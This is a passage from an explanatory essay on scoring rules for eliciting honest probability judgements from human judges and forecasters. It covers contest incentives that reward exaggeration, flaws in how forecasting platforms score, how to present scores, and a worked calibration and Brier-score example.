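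Parrish and colleagues then changed the bonuses to favour caution and told the judges that knowing when to abstain was a key part of the task. Abstentions rose from 7–8% of responses to 20–26%. Because the bonuses and the instructions changed together, it isn't clear which caused the rise. The bonuses were also stepped, unlike a smooth quadratic score. Under the original bonuses, full confidence paid the most on average for anyone at least 70% likely to be right. The judges were right about 80% of the time when they didn't abstain, so much of their boldness may have been sensible.

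Two other projects showed people a proper score, but both used a logarithmic one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, showed judges a bar graph of the score they would get if each answer proved right, and ranked them by average score. The judges were fairly well calibrated overall but overconfident when they were most sure. Since every judge saw the graph, we can't tell whether it improved or worsened their calibration.

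In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 54 people play a game. Players saw a passage of text and two candidates for the next word or part of a word, then chose the probability that the first was genuine from eleven values between 1% and 99%. Choosing 50% earned zero points, as Greenberg would recommend. Some players found the scoring hard to understand, and the researchers suspected that this might have stopped them from giving their true probabilities. They don't report that players defaulted to 99%. Any such tendency might have come partly from the instructions, which told people not to hesitate to put a high probability on one candidate if the other seemed very unlikely.

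No experiment seems to have shown judges a quadratic score and found that the display itself led them to report 100%. The effect is plausible, and people who run calibration exercises may have seen it, but the evidence for it is weak. There is much better evidence that people err towards the middle, though it comes from students betting on urns and dice in laboratories.

### When to expect each error

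The two errors probably arise in different situations. Judges are most likely to shift their reports towards 50% when they roughly know the odds, see the payoffs for both outcomes together and care about the prize on each question. They notice that a cautious report gives them a lot of protection against the unlikely outcome, and they overvalue that protection.

Judges seem more likely to err towards certainty when they see only the result of each question, or think their job is to pick the right answer. Some contests also make it rational to report certainty, and judges who do this there haven't misread the score. And many judges will say 95% simply because they feel 95% sure. The urn experiments could not detect that kind of overconfidence, because the students had no opinions of their own. On hard trivia questions, where people start out overconfident, the same display could pull every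 report towards 50% and still leave stated confidence too high on average.

That makes the two causes difficult to separate in ordinary data. A judge who is 95% sure but reports 85% will look only mildly overconfident if she is right 80% of the time. Anyone collecting judgements can do as Danz and colleagues did and mix in a few questions with known odds, such as the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn with seven red balls and three blue. A judge who answers 50% or 100% to that question has a problem with the score or the scale, and calibration training on trivia won't fix it.

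## When answering with full confidence is the winning strategy

A judge who says 100% without being certain may be responding correctly to her incentives. Some scoring schemes reward false certainty the most, and a contest can do so even when it uses a proper scoring rule. If a judge has noticed this and is acting on it, explaining the score to her again won't change her answers.

### The linear score

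The linear score gives judges points equal to the probability they put on what turned out to be true. Someone who says 80% gets 0.8 points if right and 0.2 if wrong. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the scoring guide of a large forecasting website, explains why this score fails even though it seems fair at first.

If p is the judge's true belief and q the probability she reports, her expected score is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q.

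The judge controls only q, the confidence she reports. When p is above 0.5, 2p − 1 is positive, so every increase in q raises her expected score and 100% is the best report. A judge who is 70% confident expects 0.58 points if she reports 70% and 0.70 if she reports 100%. Under the quadratic score, the same exaggeration would lower her expected score from 0.79 to 0.70.

An organiser who uses the linear score therefore learns which answer a judge prefers, but not how sure she is. Scoring judges by how often their top-rated option came true has the same effect. David Manheim, commenting on the 2020 blog post *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, points out that judges can then pick the most likely option and say 100%.

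Palfrey and Wang (2009), in *On eliciting beliefs in strategic games*, tested how people respond to the linear score. They paid 48 Princeton students to forecast moves in a recorded two-player game. Each player had chosen Green or Red, one trying to match the other's colour and the other trying to differ. The students first played ten rounds themselves. Then, for each of seven recorded pairs, they saw five rounds and forecast one player's choice in each of the next five, learning the actual choice after each forecast. A third of the students earned money by the linear score, a third by the quadratic and a third by the logarithmic. Because the logarithmic score has no lower limit, all the students had to keep their forecasts between 10% and 90%.

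The players had chosen Green 56% of the time in one role and 43% in the other, so there was little reason for extreme forecasts.

| | Linear | Quadratic | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 50% | 19.4 points | 16.4 points | 10.2 points |
| Forecasts at the 10% or 90% limit | 33.2% | 19.6% | 2.5% |
| How often those forecasts favoured the right colour | 43% | 59% | 50% (only 14 forecasts) |

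Under the linear score, students gave the highest or lowest forecast allowed a third of the time, and those forecasts were less accurate than a coin toss. Their forecasts overall had no detectable link to what the players did, while forecasts under the two proper scores had a weak one.

Still, a student who wanted the most money from the linear score should have gone to the limit whenever she thought one outcome was more likely than the other. About 30% of forecasts were exactly 50%, and more than a third were neither neutral nor extreme. The 3-point gap between the linear and quadratic averages is also uncertain, because there were only 16 students per score and the gap is about the size of the standard errors on the two averages. The difference in how often students went to the limits is more convincing, and Palfrey and Wang cite a 1989 experiment by Nelson and Bessler that also found more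 extreme forecasts under a linear score.

### Prizes and leaderboards

Even under the quadratic score, a contestant who only wants to come first may not be best served by reporting her true confidence, because a close second is no better for her than last place.

Suppose 20 people enter a contest of ten yes/no questions, with one prize for the highest total quadratic score. They all favour the same answers and believe, correctly, that each answer has a 70% chance of being right. If everyone says 70%, they tie, the organiser draws lots, and each person has a 5% chance of winning the prize.

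Suppose one of them says 100% on every question. If k answers are right, she scores k points and everyone else scores 5.1 + 0.4k. She wins only if nine or ten are right, which happens about 15% of the time. Her expected total falls from 7.9 to 7.0, but her chance of winning triples. The 19 honest entrants share the other 85%, or about 4.5% each.

Whether to claim certainty depends heavily on the number of rivals. Against a single honest opponent, a tie counts as a 50% chance of winning. Claiming certainty wins 70% of the time when there is one question, which is better than a tie, but only 15% of the time when there are ten.

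In the larger contest, she does better by saying 80% than by claiming full certainty, because she then needs only eight right answers out of ten. The table shows her chance of beating competitors who answer honestly.

| Number of questions | If she says 100% | If she says 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 15% | 38% |
| 20 | 4% | 24% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 11% |

With 20 entrants, claiming certainty no longer improves an entrant's chance of winning once there are twenty questions, but saying 80% still does with a hundred. The gain shrinks when other entrants use the same strategy. If three entrants all say 100% on ten questions, they share the 15% chance of winning and have about 5% each.

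Real contestants disagree with each other, which gives them other ways to gain by misreporting their beliefs. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters who give an event an 80% and a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports more than 90%, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks is 80% likely. The paper also quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results. He modelled the games, then modelled what his competitors were likely to submit, and searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

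Contestants who are ahead have the opposite incentive. MacKay (2025) describes the football forecasting tournaments run by the mathematics department at York in *Who has the best probabilities?* He expects people in second or third place near the end to turn a 55% belief into a forecast of 100%. When he was leading the first tournament, he gave much more cautious probabilities for the last few games than he had calculated.

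Adding questions doesn't always fix this. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) analyse a contest in which one expert knows the true chances and everyone else can only say 50%. If the true chances are 90% and there are at least 32 questions, the expert is more likely to win if she says 70% than if she stays close to 90%, because she gives up some of her lead to make it safer. But they also prove that two contestants will stay roughly honest if each thinks she could win and neither can predict the other's forecasts well.

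Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honest forecasting strictly the best strategy if forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. They propose holding a lottery for each question, in which a forecaster's chance of winning depends on how her score compares with the others' average. The prize goes to whoever wins the most lotteries. But Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say in *WOMAC* that no meaningful competition has ever used this method, partly because organisers don't want chance to decide the winner. They suggest comparing each forecaster with a combination of her rivals' best forecasts, which is less subject to luck than the outcomes are. On real forecasting data, this method was better at identifying people who went on to do well on other questions, though they have not fully worked out its incentives.

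Exaggeration can sometimes help the organiser. Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a simple average of strategic forecasts can be more accurate than that of honest ones. But this doesn't help someone who needs to know how far to trust a particular judge.

### What forecasting platforms reward

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, looked for these incentives on three public websites: Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell. They simulated a tournament in which forecasters answered ten yes/no questions and aimed to finish in the top five. The most successful strategy was to forecast skilfully but change the forecast closest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random. Equally skilled forecasters who reported every forecast honestly reached the top five least often, behind even unskilled forecasters who got lucky.

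They also found a flaw in the way Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell adapted the Brier score. These sites averaged a forecaster's daily losses over the time a question was open, and a question could close early if the event happened. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks' time, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves "no". If the event happens, the forecasts from those two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who believes 10% should therefore start by saying

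0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or about 74%,

and drop to zero once the two weeks are over. In a more extreme case, where the event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, Sempere and Lawsen put the best opening forecast at 99.86%. That is a slip, because their own formula gives about 88%. On a real question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, the crowd's early forecasts looked too high in just this way, though they doubt that anyone did it deliberately. Good Judgment's staff told them that they already knew about the flaw and had raised it during the US government's forecasting tournament, where other participants voted against fixing it.

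Forecasters could also gain by choosing which questions to answer. If a site ranks people by average Brier score, someone averaging 0.16 should skip every question she would put between 20% and 80%, even if she knows the exact probability.

Sempere and Lawsen propose several remedies:

- giving out prizes by lottery, with more tickets for better scores
- awarding prizes over many more questions
- making everyone forecast every question, or filling the gaps with the crowd's forecast
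- weighting each day by the time the question was due to stay open, even if it closes early
- keeping winners anonymous, so that they can't trade on their rank
- rewarding groups for their joint score, so that members share what they know

They acknowledge that the lottery is hard to design. If good scores earn only a few extra tickets, people have little reason to work at forecasting, and if good scores earn too many, people again have an incentive to exaggerate.

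Good Judgment Open's FAQ, last updated in June 2024, still describes a Brier score relative to the crowd, multiplied by the share of possible days on which the forecaster had a forecast. Questions about whether something will happen before a date still generally close as soon as it happens, so the flaw appears to remain. Skipping a question still carries no penalty. CSET-Foretell passed through two other institutions and ended as the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has now closed.

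Metaculus already weighted days correctly in 2021, but some of its tournaments gave one person more than 90% of the prize money. In *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, Sylvain announced a new system in 2024. Forecasters now earn points for beating other people's logarithmic scores, and their share of the prize pool is proportional to the square of their total. In *New Tournament Scoring*, Sylvain explains that Metaculus rejected prizes proportional to the total itself because everyone would have received very little. In past tournaments, the new system would have cut the top forecaster's average share from 41% to 21%.

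Squaring still rewards gambling, but mainly by people with low totals. If a forecaster with 1,200 points takes an even gamble to win or lose 40, the expected square of her total rises by only about 0.1%. For a forecaster with 40 points, it doubles. Metaculus calls the system "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions. In 2020, someone replying for Metaculus to *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* thought that more than 20 questions would probably be enough to stop people winning with extreme forecasts. The example of the 20 entrants suggests that this is about enough to discourage claims of certainty, but far too few to discourage milder exaggeration when only first place wins a prize.

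### Judges with nothing at stake

Many judges aren't competing for anything. A judge who earns a flat fee per question, or very little for her score, may say 100% because it is the quickest way to finish. Suppose a quadratic point is worth 10 cents. A judge who is 70% sure loses less than one cent on average by saying 100%. If working out how sure she is takes five seconds, and her time is worth $15 an hour, an honest answer costs her about two cents in time.

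The quickest answer is 100% on a form that treats clicking an option as full confidence, but it may be 50% on a form whose slider starts there. Low stakes can't explain every extreme answer, since Joan Sieber's students gave more of them when the exam counted.

Sometimes a judge cares about their score under only one of the outcomes. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading CSET-Foretell forecaster on whether the US government would sue a big technology company. A "yes" would soon earn him a lot of points, but a "no" might take years, by which time he probably wouldn't care about his score. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows that anyone who values later rewards less has a reason to exaggerate the chance of the earlier outcome, even under the quadratic score. Someone who believes 30% and values points from a distant "no" at half their worth does best to say 46%, or 100% if those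 points are worth nothing to her.

### How to recognise a strategist

Nobody seems to have tested ways to tell strategic judges from confused or sincerely overconfident ones, but the strategic judges' incentives suggest some signs to look for.

An organiser can ask a judge, outside the contest, how many of her last ten "100%" answers she expects to be right. A judge who sincerely feels certain should say nine or ten, while one who answers 100% as a strategy might say seven. A small shortfall from ten means little, because people often give a lower figure for a batch of answers than for each one separately. A judge who misunderstands the scoring might also say seven, but she will give a reason like "that's how you get the full point", whereas a strategic judge can explain why she needed to beat the others.

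A strategist also becomes bolder when she is behind on the leaderboard and more cautious when she is ahead, and she may claim certainty on questions that everyone else puts near 50%. An overconfident judge is most certain about the subjects she thinks she knows, whatever her rank. A judge who just wants to finish says 100% on easy and hard questions alike, and spends no longer on the hard ones.

Questions with known odds, such as the one about the urn with seven red balls and three blue, can also help here, but only outside the contest. A judge who is merely overconfident about trivia will say 70%. During a contest, a strategist and a confused judge might both say 100%, so the organiser can ask again with no ranking and a worthwhile payment proportional to the quadratic score. A strategist should then switch to 70%, and a judge who still says 100% probably needs a better explanation of the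 score.

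## Choosing a score and showing it to judges

Whoever collects the judgements decides whether to pay judges for good confidence estimates, which score to use, how much of the score to explain, what form the judges fill in, and when they see their results. The evidence on these choices is uneven, and for some of them arithmetic is a better guide than any experiment.

### Whether to pay on the score

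Sonnemans and Offerman tested whether paying by the quadratic score makes people try harder. Their volunteers saw 20 wheels of fortune, each partly blue and partly yellow in unknown proportions. For each wheel, they could ask for up to 20 practice spins, which took a little over three seconds each. They then stated the chance that the next spin would land on blue. The analysis covered 23 people paid by the quadratic score and 33 paid a flat fee.

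The two groups asked for about the same number of spins, and their answers were about equally accurate. On three of the wheels, the paid group's answers were less accurate. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The researchers dropped four people who had misunderstood the task, all from the paid group, whose instructions were longer and more complicated.

Sonnemans and Offerman still prefer to pay participants. They suspect that their volunteers enjoyed the task, and that people with two tasks would neglect the unpaid one. This worry is reasonable when judges earn money for picking answers and treat stating their confidence as secondary. Other evidence is mixed. In *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, slides on their own experiments, Healy and Kagel cite a 2013 study in which payment did better than no payment. They also warn that unpaid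 answers are noisier and more often a default such as 50%.

Paying a fixed amount of money per point brings back the problem of risk aversion. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a known correction, adjusting the payments to how the judge values money. If $100 is worth only ten times as much to her as $1, her satisfaction may grow with the square root of her pay, and paying her the square of her quadratic score would correct for this. Few organisers know how their judges value money, so it is simpler to offer a fixed prize and let a judge's reported confidence affect her chance of winning it.

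### Which rule to use

The logarithmic score is the main alternative to the quadratic score. A judge who states confidence q in her answer gets ln q points if she is right and ln(1 − q) if she is wrong, where ln is the natural logarithm. Both scores are negative or zero, and higher is better.

Greenberg built his "Practical" score from the logarithmic one. He shifted it so that a pure guess earns nothing, and stretched it so that the best possible answer earns 10 points. Judges can't claim more than 99%. On a two-way question, the score is

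- 10 × ln(2q) / ln 1.98 points if the answer is right
- 10 × ln(2(1 − q)) / ln 1.98 points if the answer is wrong.

His method works on any proper score. Applying it to the quadratic score, without the cap, gives 10 − 40(1 − q)² points for a right answer and 10 − 40q² for a wrong one. The last column of the table shows this "centred" quadratic score. Each cell gives the points for a right answer, then for a wrong one.

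| Stated confidence | Quadratic | Logarithmic | Practical | Centred quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 / 0.75 | −0.69 / −0.69 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 70% | 0.91 / 0.51 | −0.36 / −1.20 | 4.9 / −7.5 | 6.4 / −9.6 |
| 90% | 0.99 / 0.19 | −0.11 / −2.30 | 8.6 / −23.6 | 9.6 / −22.4 |
| 99% | 1.00 / 0.02 | −0.01 / −4.61 | 10.0 / −57.3 | 10.0 / −29.2 |

The logarithmic score has no lower limit. Someone who raises her confidence from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 points if she is right and loses another 2.3 if she is wrong. If she reports 100% and is wrong, she loses infinitely many points, which no later success can make up for. Healy points out that, without a lower limit, the score also can't be converted into a chance of winning a prize unless the organiser restricts how extreme the reports can be.

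The two scores also differ in how heavily they penalize the same error at different probabilities. Suppose one judge believes 50% and says 59%, and another believes 90% and says 99%. Under the quadratic score, each loses 0.0081 points on average. Under the logarithmic score, the second judge loses almost nine times as much as the first. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) therefore treats the choice of score as a choice about which errors matter. It favours the logarithmic score for models that predict extreme weather, and the quadratic score for political forecasts that help campaigns find close races.

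One advantage of the logarithmic score is that a judge's total over many questions depends only on the probability she gave to all the actual outcomes together. If she gave 80% and 50% to two independent events and both happened, her total is ln 0.8 + ln 0.5 = ln 0.4, the same as if she had given 40% to the pair. When a question has more than two options, the logarithmic score is also the only strictly proper score, apart from rescaled versions, that ignores how she divided the remaining probability among the wrong options.

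Greenberg argues that a training program may sometimes have to give up properness to get points that people understand. He gives up very little with the Practical score. A judge still does best by reporting her true confidence if it is between a pure guess and 99%, and she has to understate it only if she is surer than that. He gives up more on questions where the judge gives a range, such as "between 10 and 100". Proper scores for ranges can take points away from a judge whose range contains the truth. His replacements award points in that case, and more points the closer the truth is to the middle of the range, but he acknowledges that they are not proper.

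The Practical score fixes the confusing signs but does little to limit large losses. One wrong answer at 99% cancels the points from almost six perfect answers. The centred quadratic score has the same intuitive signs, and its largest loss is 30 points, for a wrong answer at 100%. It is the ordinary quadratic score multiplied by 40, minus 30, so it rewards honesty in the same way. It seems the better choice for most judges, whose errors at 60% or 80% matter as much as their errors at 99%. The logarithmic score suits work where the difference between a 1% risk and a 0.1% risk matters. Neither score guarantees better judges, and in one trial, feedback using the Practical score did not improve calibration.

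### How much to explain

An organiser can show judges the formula, give them a table of payoffs, or tell them that honest answers serve them best. Sonnemans and Offerman gave people a table with the payoff for every whole percentage from 0 to 100, but not the formula. They also told people that it was in their interest to report their true beliefs.

Artinger, Exadaktylos and colleagues (2010), in *Applying Quadratic Scoring Rule transparently in multiple choice settings*, object that people given assurances of this kind have to trust the experimenter instead of understanding the incentive. They wanted 120 participants to see how the score worked. The participants predicted how a stranger would divide 90 units of money by spreading their probability over ten possible amounts. A simple table of right and wrong can't cover this case, so the researchers split the score into two columns. One showed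 the reward for the probability placed on the amount the stranger chose, and the other showed the cost of the probability placed on each of the other amounts. Someone who put 70% on the correct amount and 20% and 10% on two others earned 19.10 − 0.40 − 0.10, or 18.60 units.

Participants then answered three practice questions, with up to four attempts at each. The first only required them to look up a number in the table, and 17% got it wrong on their first attempt. Only 52% got all three questions right on the first attempt, but 96% solved the third and hardest one within four attempts.

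These results show that people can learn to read a payoff table if they have time to practise. All three questions tested arithmetic, so we don't know whether people understood why honest reporting gives the best expected score. The experiment also had no comparison group without the table or the practice, so we can't tell whether either one made the stated probabilities more honest.

The main evidence for telling judges less is the experiment by Danz and colleagues, in which showing people the exact odds roughly doubled their errors. Healy and Kagel got a different result. They gave 122 people a quadratic score that set the chance of winning $8, with the odds on the screen, and gave another 63 people no details. When the chance of red was 12 in 20, 97% of the people who saw the odds correctly said 60%, as did 92% of those who didn't. For a fair coin, the figures were 85% and 94%. Healy and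 Kagel suspect that the earlier experiment's layout caused some of its errors, because people clicked on a slider and may have overlooked the true probability on a busy screen.

They also had people answer in pairs and read the pairs' chat messages. Of the 61 pairs who saw the quadratic odds, 18 played with the display to see what different answers would pay or reported something other than the belief they had stated. None of the 31 pairs without details did so. Most of this happened on hard questions, when people had little idea of the answer. In one pair, who were asked whether students at a prestigious university would know the capital of Australia, a partner who had said 90% asked whether they should go higher, and the other suggested 95% or 100%. They chose 100% after noticing that "100 gets the higher probability". This is only one pair, and they were already leaning upwards, but the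 display seems to have helped push them to 100%.

Most people seem honest without much encouragement. Healy and Kagel also tried a linear score on 60 people, without telling them how best to answer. When the chance of red was 60%, saying 100% would have given them the best chance of the prize, yet about 90% of them said 60%. The question was easy and the answer was on the screen, so this result is only weak evidence about contests or hard trivia.

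Healy and Kagel recommend explaining the payment in the instructions, leaving it off the screen where judges answer, and telling judges that answering truthfully maximises their expected earnings. This seems right, as long as anyone who asks can see the formula. But the assurance must be true, and it would be false for a linear score or a contest with a single prize. Judges who discover that an assurance was false will have good reason to ignore the next one.

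### What the judge fills in

The clearest format for a two-way question is to have the judge pick an answer and then enter a confidence from 50% to 100%. A forecast of whether an event will happen needs the whole scale from 0 to 100%. In both cases the confidence box should start empty, so nobody submits a default by accident.

The lower limit also affects incentives. *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2026) points out that paying for accurate confidence can tempt judges to pick an obviously wrong answer. A lower limit of 50% removes this temptation on a two-way question, but a limit of 25% isn't enough on a question with four options under the ordinary quadratic score. A judge whose best option has a 40% chance of being right expects 0.76 points if she chooses it and reports 40%. If she picks an option with a 1% chance and reports 25%, she expects 0.93. Greenberg's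 method solves this if the form enforces the limit, because a hopeless answer then earns nothing on average.

Pęski and Stewart also prove that if judges earn money for each right answer on a test, no payment scheme can reward honest reports of their chance of scoring above, say, 15 out of 20 without giving some of them a reason to do badly. The organiser can safely ask instead how many answers judges expect to get right.

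Greenberg gives three reasons for his upper limit of 99%. It prevents enormous losses under a logarithmic score, people have little feeling for the difference between very small probabilities, and nobody could practise enough to become calibrated on events that happen once in a thousand times. The first reason hardly applies to the quadratic score, because 99% and 100% receive almost the same score. The cap still reminds judges that they could be wrong, but it doesn't correct overconfidence, because someone who would have said 100% will probably say 99%.

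#### Choosing between bets

The organiser can offer the judge a series of bets instead of a score. Healy describes a list of 100 rows, in each of which the judge chooses between $8 if her answer is right and a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning $8. The ticket's chance is 1% in the first row, 2% in the second and so on. A judge who is 70% sure should prefer to bet on her answer until the ticket's chance reaches 70%, and take the ticket after that. The row where she switches reveals her confidence. The computer then picks one row at random and pays her according to her choice in it.

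The judge doesn't have to fill in 100 rows, because the one number she enters determines her choice in each of them. If she enters 80% when she is only 70% sure, she will get a bet on her answer in some rows where the ticket was better. She can see this by comparing two options in one row, whereas the binarised quadratic score requires her to combine her own uncertainty with two sets of odds.

With the list, her chance of winning is half her quadratic score, plus 50 percentage points if her answer is right. This extra reward for being right means she always wants to pick the best answer, however many options there are. The drawback is that misreporting lowers her chance of winning only half as much as it does under the binarised quadratic score. A ten-point exaggeration lowers it by just half a percentage point.

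In Healy and Kagel's experiment, the bets and the quadratic score produced similar accuracy, but only 5 of the 61 pairs who used the bets played with the display or departed from their stated beliefs. Healy and Kagel recommend the bets.

Bets can also measure how sure people are of a numerical estimate. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025) showed people a grid of 100 black and white squares for either a quarter of a second or up to 30 seconds. Each person estimated the chance that a randomly chosen square was white. They then chose between a bet that paid $3 if their estimate was within three percentage points of the truth and one that paid $3 with a known probability. As expected, people were more willing to bet on their estimates after the longer look.

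#### Asking for a full distribution

When the answer is a number, the organiser can divide the possible values into ranges and ask for the probability of each, such as the chance that a team will score 13 to 18 points or 19 to 24. Earlier research suggested that this reduces overconfidence by making people think about outcomes they would otherwise ignore. The evidence was that people who assigned these probabilities implied wider ranges than people who stated a range directly.

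In *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2022) suspected that the form itself caused the difference, because people may feel they should put something in every box. In ten preregistered studies, they asked people to predict sports results or other people's preferences. Only some participants filled in a full distribution, but all of them then rated their confidence in their best guess the same way.

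Filling in a distribution usually made people more confident. In one study of American football, guesses were within five points of the true score 38% of the time, while people put the chance of this at 61% on average. Those who had filled in a distribution put it about 4 percentage points higher than those who had answered no extra question. In two basketball studies, the increase was about 5 percentage points, and one study found no effect. The order of the questions made no clear difference. People were already overconfident, so the extra confidence made their calibration worse.

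Ticking the ranges that seemed possible, without giving them probabilities, didn't have this effect. When people ticked ranges first and then filled in a distribution, more than 60% put some probability on ranges they had not ticked. This supports the suspicion that the form makes distributions artificially wide. An organiser who needs the whole distribution should still ask for it, but shouldn't expect it to make judges humbler.

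### When to show the score

Greenberg's program shows a score after every practice question, but the score for one question mostly reflects whether the judge happened to be right. Metaculus likewise tells its forecasters that scores on individual questions are not very informative.

An average is better, but it still depends heavily on luck. A calibrated judge who says 70% on every question has a long-run average of 1.6 points per question under the centred quadratic score. Luck typically moves her average up or down by about 1.6 points over 20 questions, and by about 0.7 over 100. If she exaggerated to 80% every time, her long-run average would fall by only 0.4 points. Judges should therefore see their average confidence and the share of their answers that were right alongside their average score, so they can tell whether they are overconfident or underconfident.

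#### How Metaculus does it

Metaculus gives forecasters two main scores, both based on the logarithmic score. It found that the plain logarithmic score, which is never positive on yes/no questions, confused people. One of the two, the Baseline score, compares a forecast with chance. On a yes/no question, a forecast of 50% scores 0, and a forecast of 80% earns 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it doesn't. Someone who believes 80% therefore expects about 28 points from an honest forecast and about 21 from saying 90%. Metaculus accepts forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, so Baseline scores on these questions range from −897 to 99.9.

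The Peer score compares a forecast with everyone else's on the same question. It is the average difference between the forecaster's logarithmic score and each of the others', multiplied by 100. The Peer scores on a question add up to zero, so a forecaster doesn't gain by choosing questions on which everyone does well. Metaculus ranks people in tournaments by their total Peer score, and gives less weight to questions whose answers are likely to be correlated.

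Both scores are averages over the whole time a question was due to stay open. In the site's example, a forecaster ignores a five-day question on the first day, then earns −32, 49, 49 and 68 over the next four days. The first day counts as zero, so her average is about 27. She earns points on the fourth day without doing anything, because her last forecast stands until she changes it. If a question closes early, the remaining days count as zero, which stops forecasters from gaining by exaggerating the chance of an early "yes".

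Metaculus also hides the crowd's forecast at the start of many tournament questions, so that people can't earn a decent score by copying it. This is sensible for anyone who wants independent judgements. The time-averaging matters only if judges can change their answers.

### A default for two-way questions

For an organiser who wants honest confidence from judges with no other stake in the answers, a reasonable default is:

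1. Ask the judge to pick an answer and type a confidence from 50% to 99% in an empty box.
2. Pay a flat fee, plus a small bonus that depends on a bet on one randomly chosen question.
3. Explain the bonus in the instructions and keep the payoffs off the answer screen.
4. After each block of at least 20 questions, show the average centred quadratic score, the average confidence and the share of right answers.

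The instructions could read: "Pick the answer you think is more likely to be right. Then enter the chance that it is right, where 50% is a pure guess. You are most likely to get the bonus if you enter what you really think. If you want to know how we calculate the bonus, please ask."

The flat fee protects judges from bad luck, and the bonus gives them a reason to think about their confidence as well as their answer. Drawing one question at random keeps the bonus affordable and prevents judges from using one answer to offset the risk on another. The feedback score doesn't affect pay, so it only needs to be easy to read. If the right answers won't be known for months, the organiser can leave out the feedback and draw the bonus later. Nobody has tested this combination as a whole, so it is worthwhile to run a pilot that includes a few questions with known odds.

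Before starting, judges should take a short quiz on what to enter and why, rather than on the payoff table.

| Question | Model answer |
|---|---|
| An urn holds seven red balls and three blue. You predict that a random draw will be red. What confidence should you enter? | 70%, because the draw will be red seven times in ten. |
| You have no idea which of two answers is right. What should you enter? | 50%. |
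| You are 70% sure. Would entering 99% improve your chance of the bonus? | No. It would help if you were right but hurt more if you were wrong. Overall, your chance would fall from about 75% to 70%. |
| You are 80% sure. Would entering 60% be safer? | No. The prize is fixed, so only your chance of winning it matters, and that would fall from 82% to 80%. |
| You enter 70% and your answer is right. Should you have entered more? | You can't tell from one answer. If you enter 70% many times, about three answers in ten should be wrong. |

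Judges should be free to try again, since Artinger and colleagues' participants improved quickly with repeated attempts. After a second mistake, the organiser can show the model answer and ask a similar question with different numbers. Recording first attempts is useful because they show who found the task confusing. If the organiser later excludes those judges, they should report the results with and without them.

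## Measuring a judge's calibration and correcting it by formula

Anyone who has a judge's answers, her confidence in each one, and the right answers can test how well calibrated she is. If her confidence is off in a consistent way, they can correct her later confidence ratings with a formula instead of training her.

Suppose a judge called Dana answers 100 two-way questions and uses only three levels of confidence.

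| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 20 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 points |

Her average confidence is (50 × 1.00 + 30 × 0.80 + 20 × 0.60) / 100 = 0.86. She got 73 of the 100 answers right, so her overconfidence is 0.86 − 0.73 = 0.13.

Expected calibration error is the average size of the gaps, with each group weighted by its share of the answers. For Dana it is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.13. This equals her overconfidence because none of her groups is underconfident. If she had got 16 of her 60% answers right instead of 12, her overconfidence would fall to 0.09, but her expected calibration error would rise to 0.17.

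Her Brier score is the average squared loss per answer. Her ten wrong answers at 100% lose one point each. The 80% group loses 21 × 0.04 + 9 × 0.64, or 6.6 points, and the 60% group loses 12 × 0.16 + 8 × 0.36, or 4.8. The total is 21.4 points over 100 answers, for a Brier score of 0.214. Nearly half of the loss comes from the ten wrong answers she was certain about.

### Splitting the Brier score

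A Brier score of 0.214 doesn't show whether Dana lacks knowledge or misjudges how much she has. Guthrie and Franck (2023), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, give a formula from 1973 by Allan Murphy that separates the two:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration loss.

- Uncertainty is the share of right answers times the share of wrong ones, 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.197. A judge who got the same answers right and said 73% every time would have this score.
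- Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the groups. It is 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.73)² + 0.3 × (0.70 − 0.73)² + 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.73)² = 0.006, and higher is better.
- Calibration loss is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. It is 0.5 × 0.20² + 0.3 × 0.10² + 0.2 × 0² = 0.023, and lower is better. Researchers often call it "reliability", which makes it sound as if higher were better.

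Dana would have scored better by saying 73% every time, because exaggerating her confidence hurts her score more than her discrimination helps it. If she had said 80%, 70% and 60% instead of 100%, 80% and 60%, her calibration loss would be zero and her Brier score 0.191. She would have needed no new knowledge to do this, since her answers and the way she grouped them would be the same. To get below 0.191, she would have to answer more questions correctly or get better at telling her strong answers from her weak ones.

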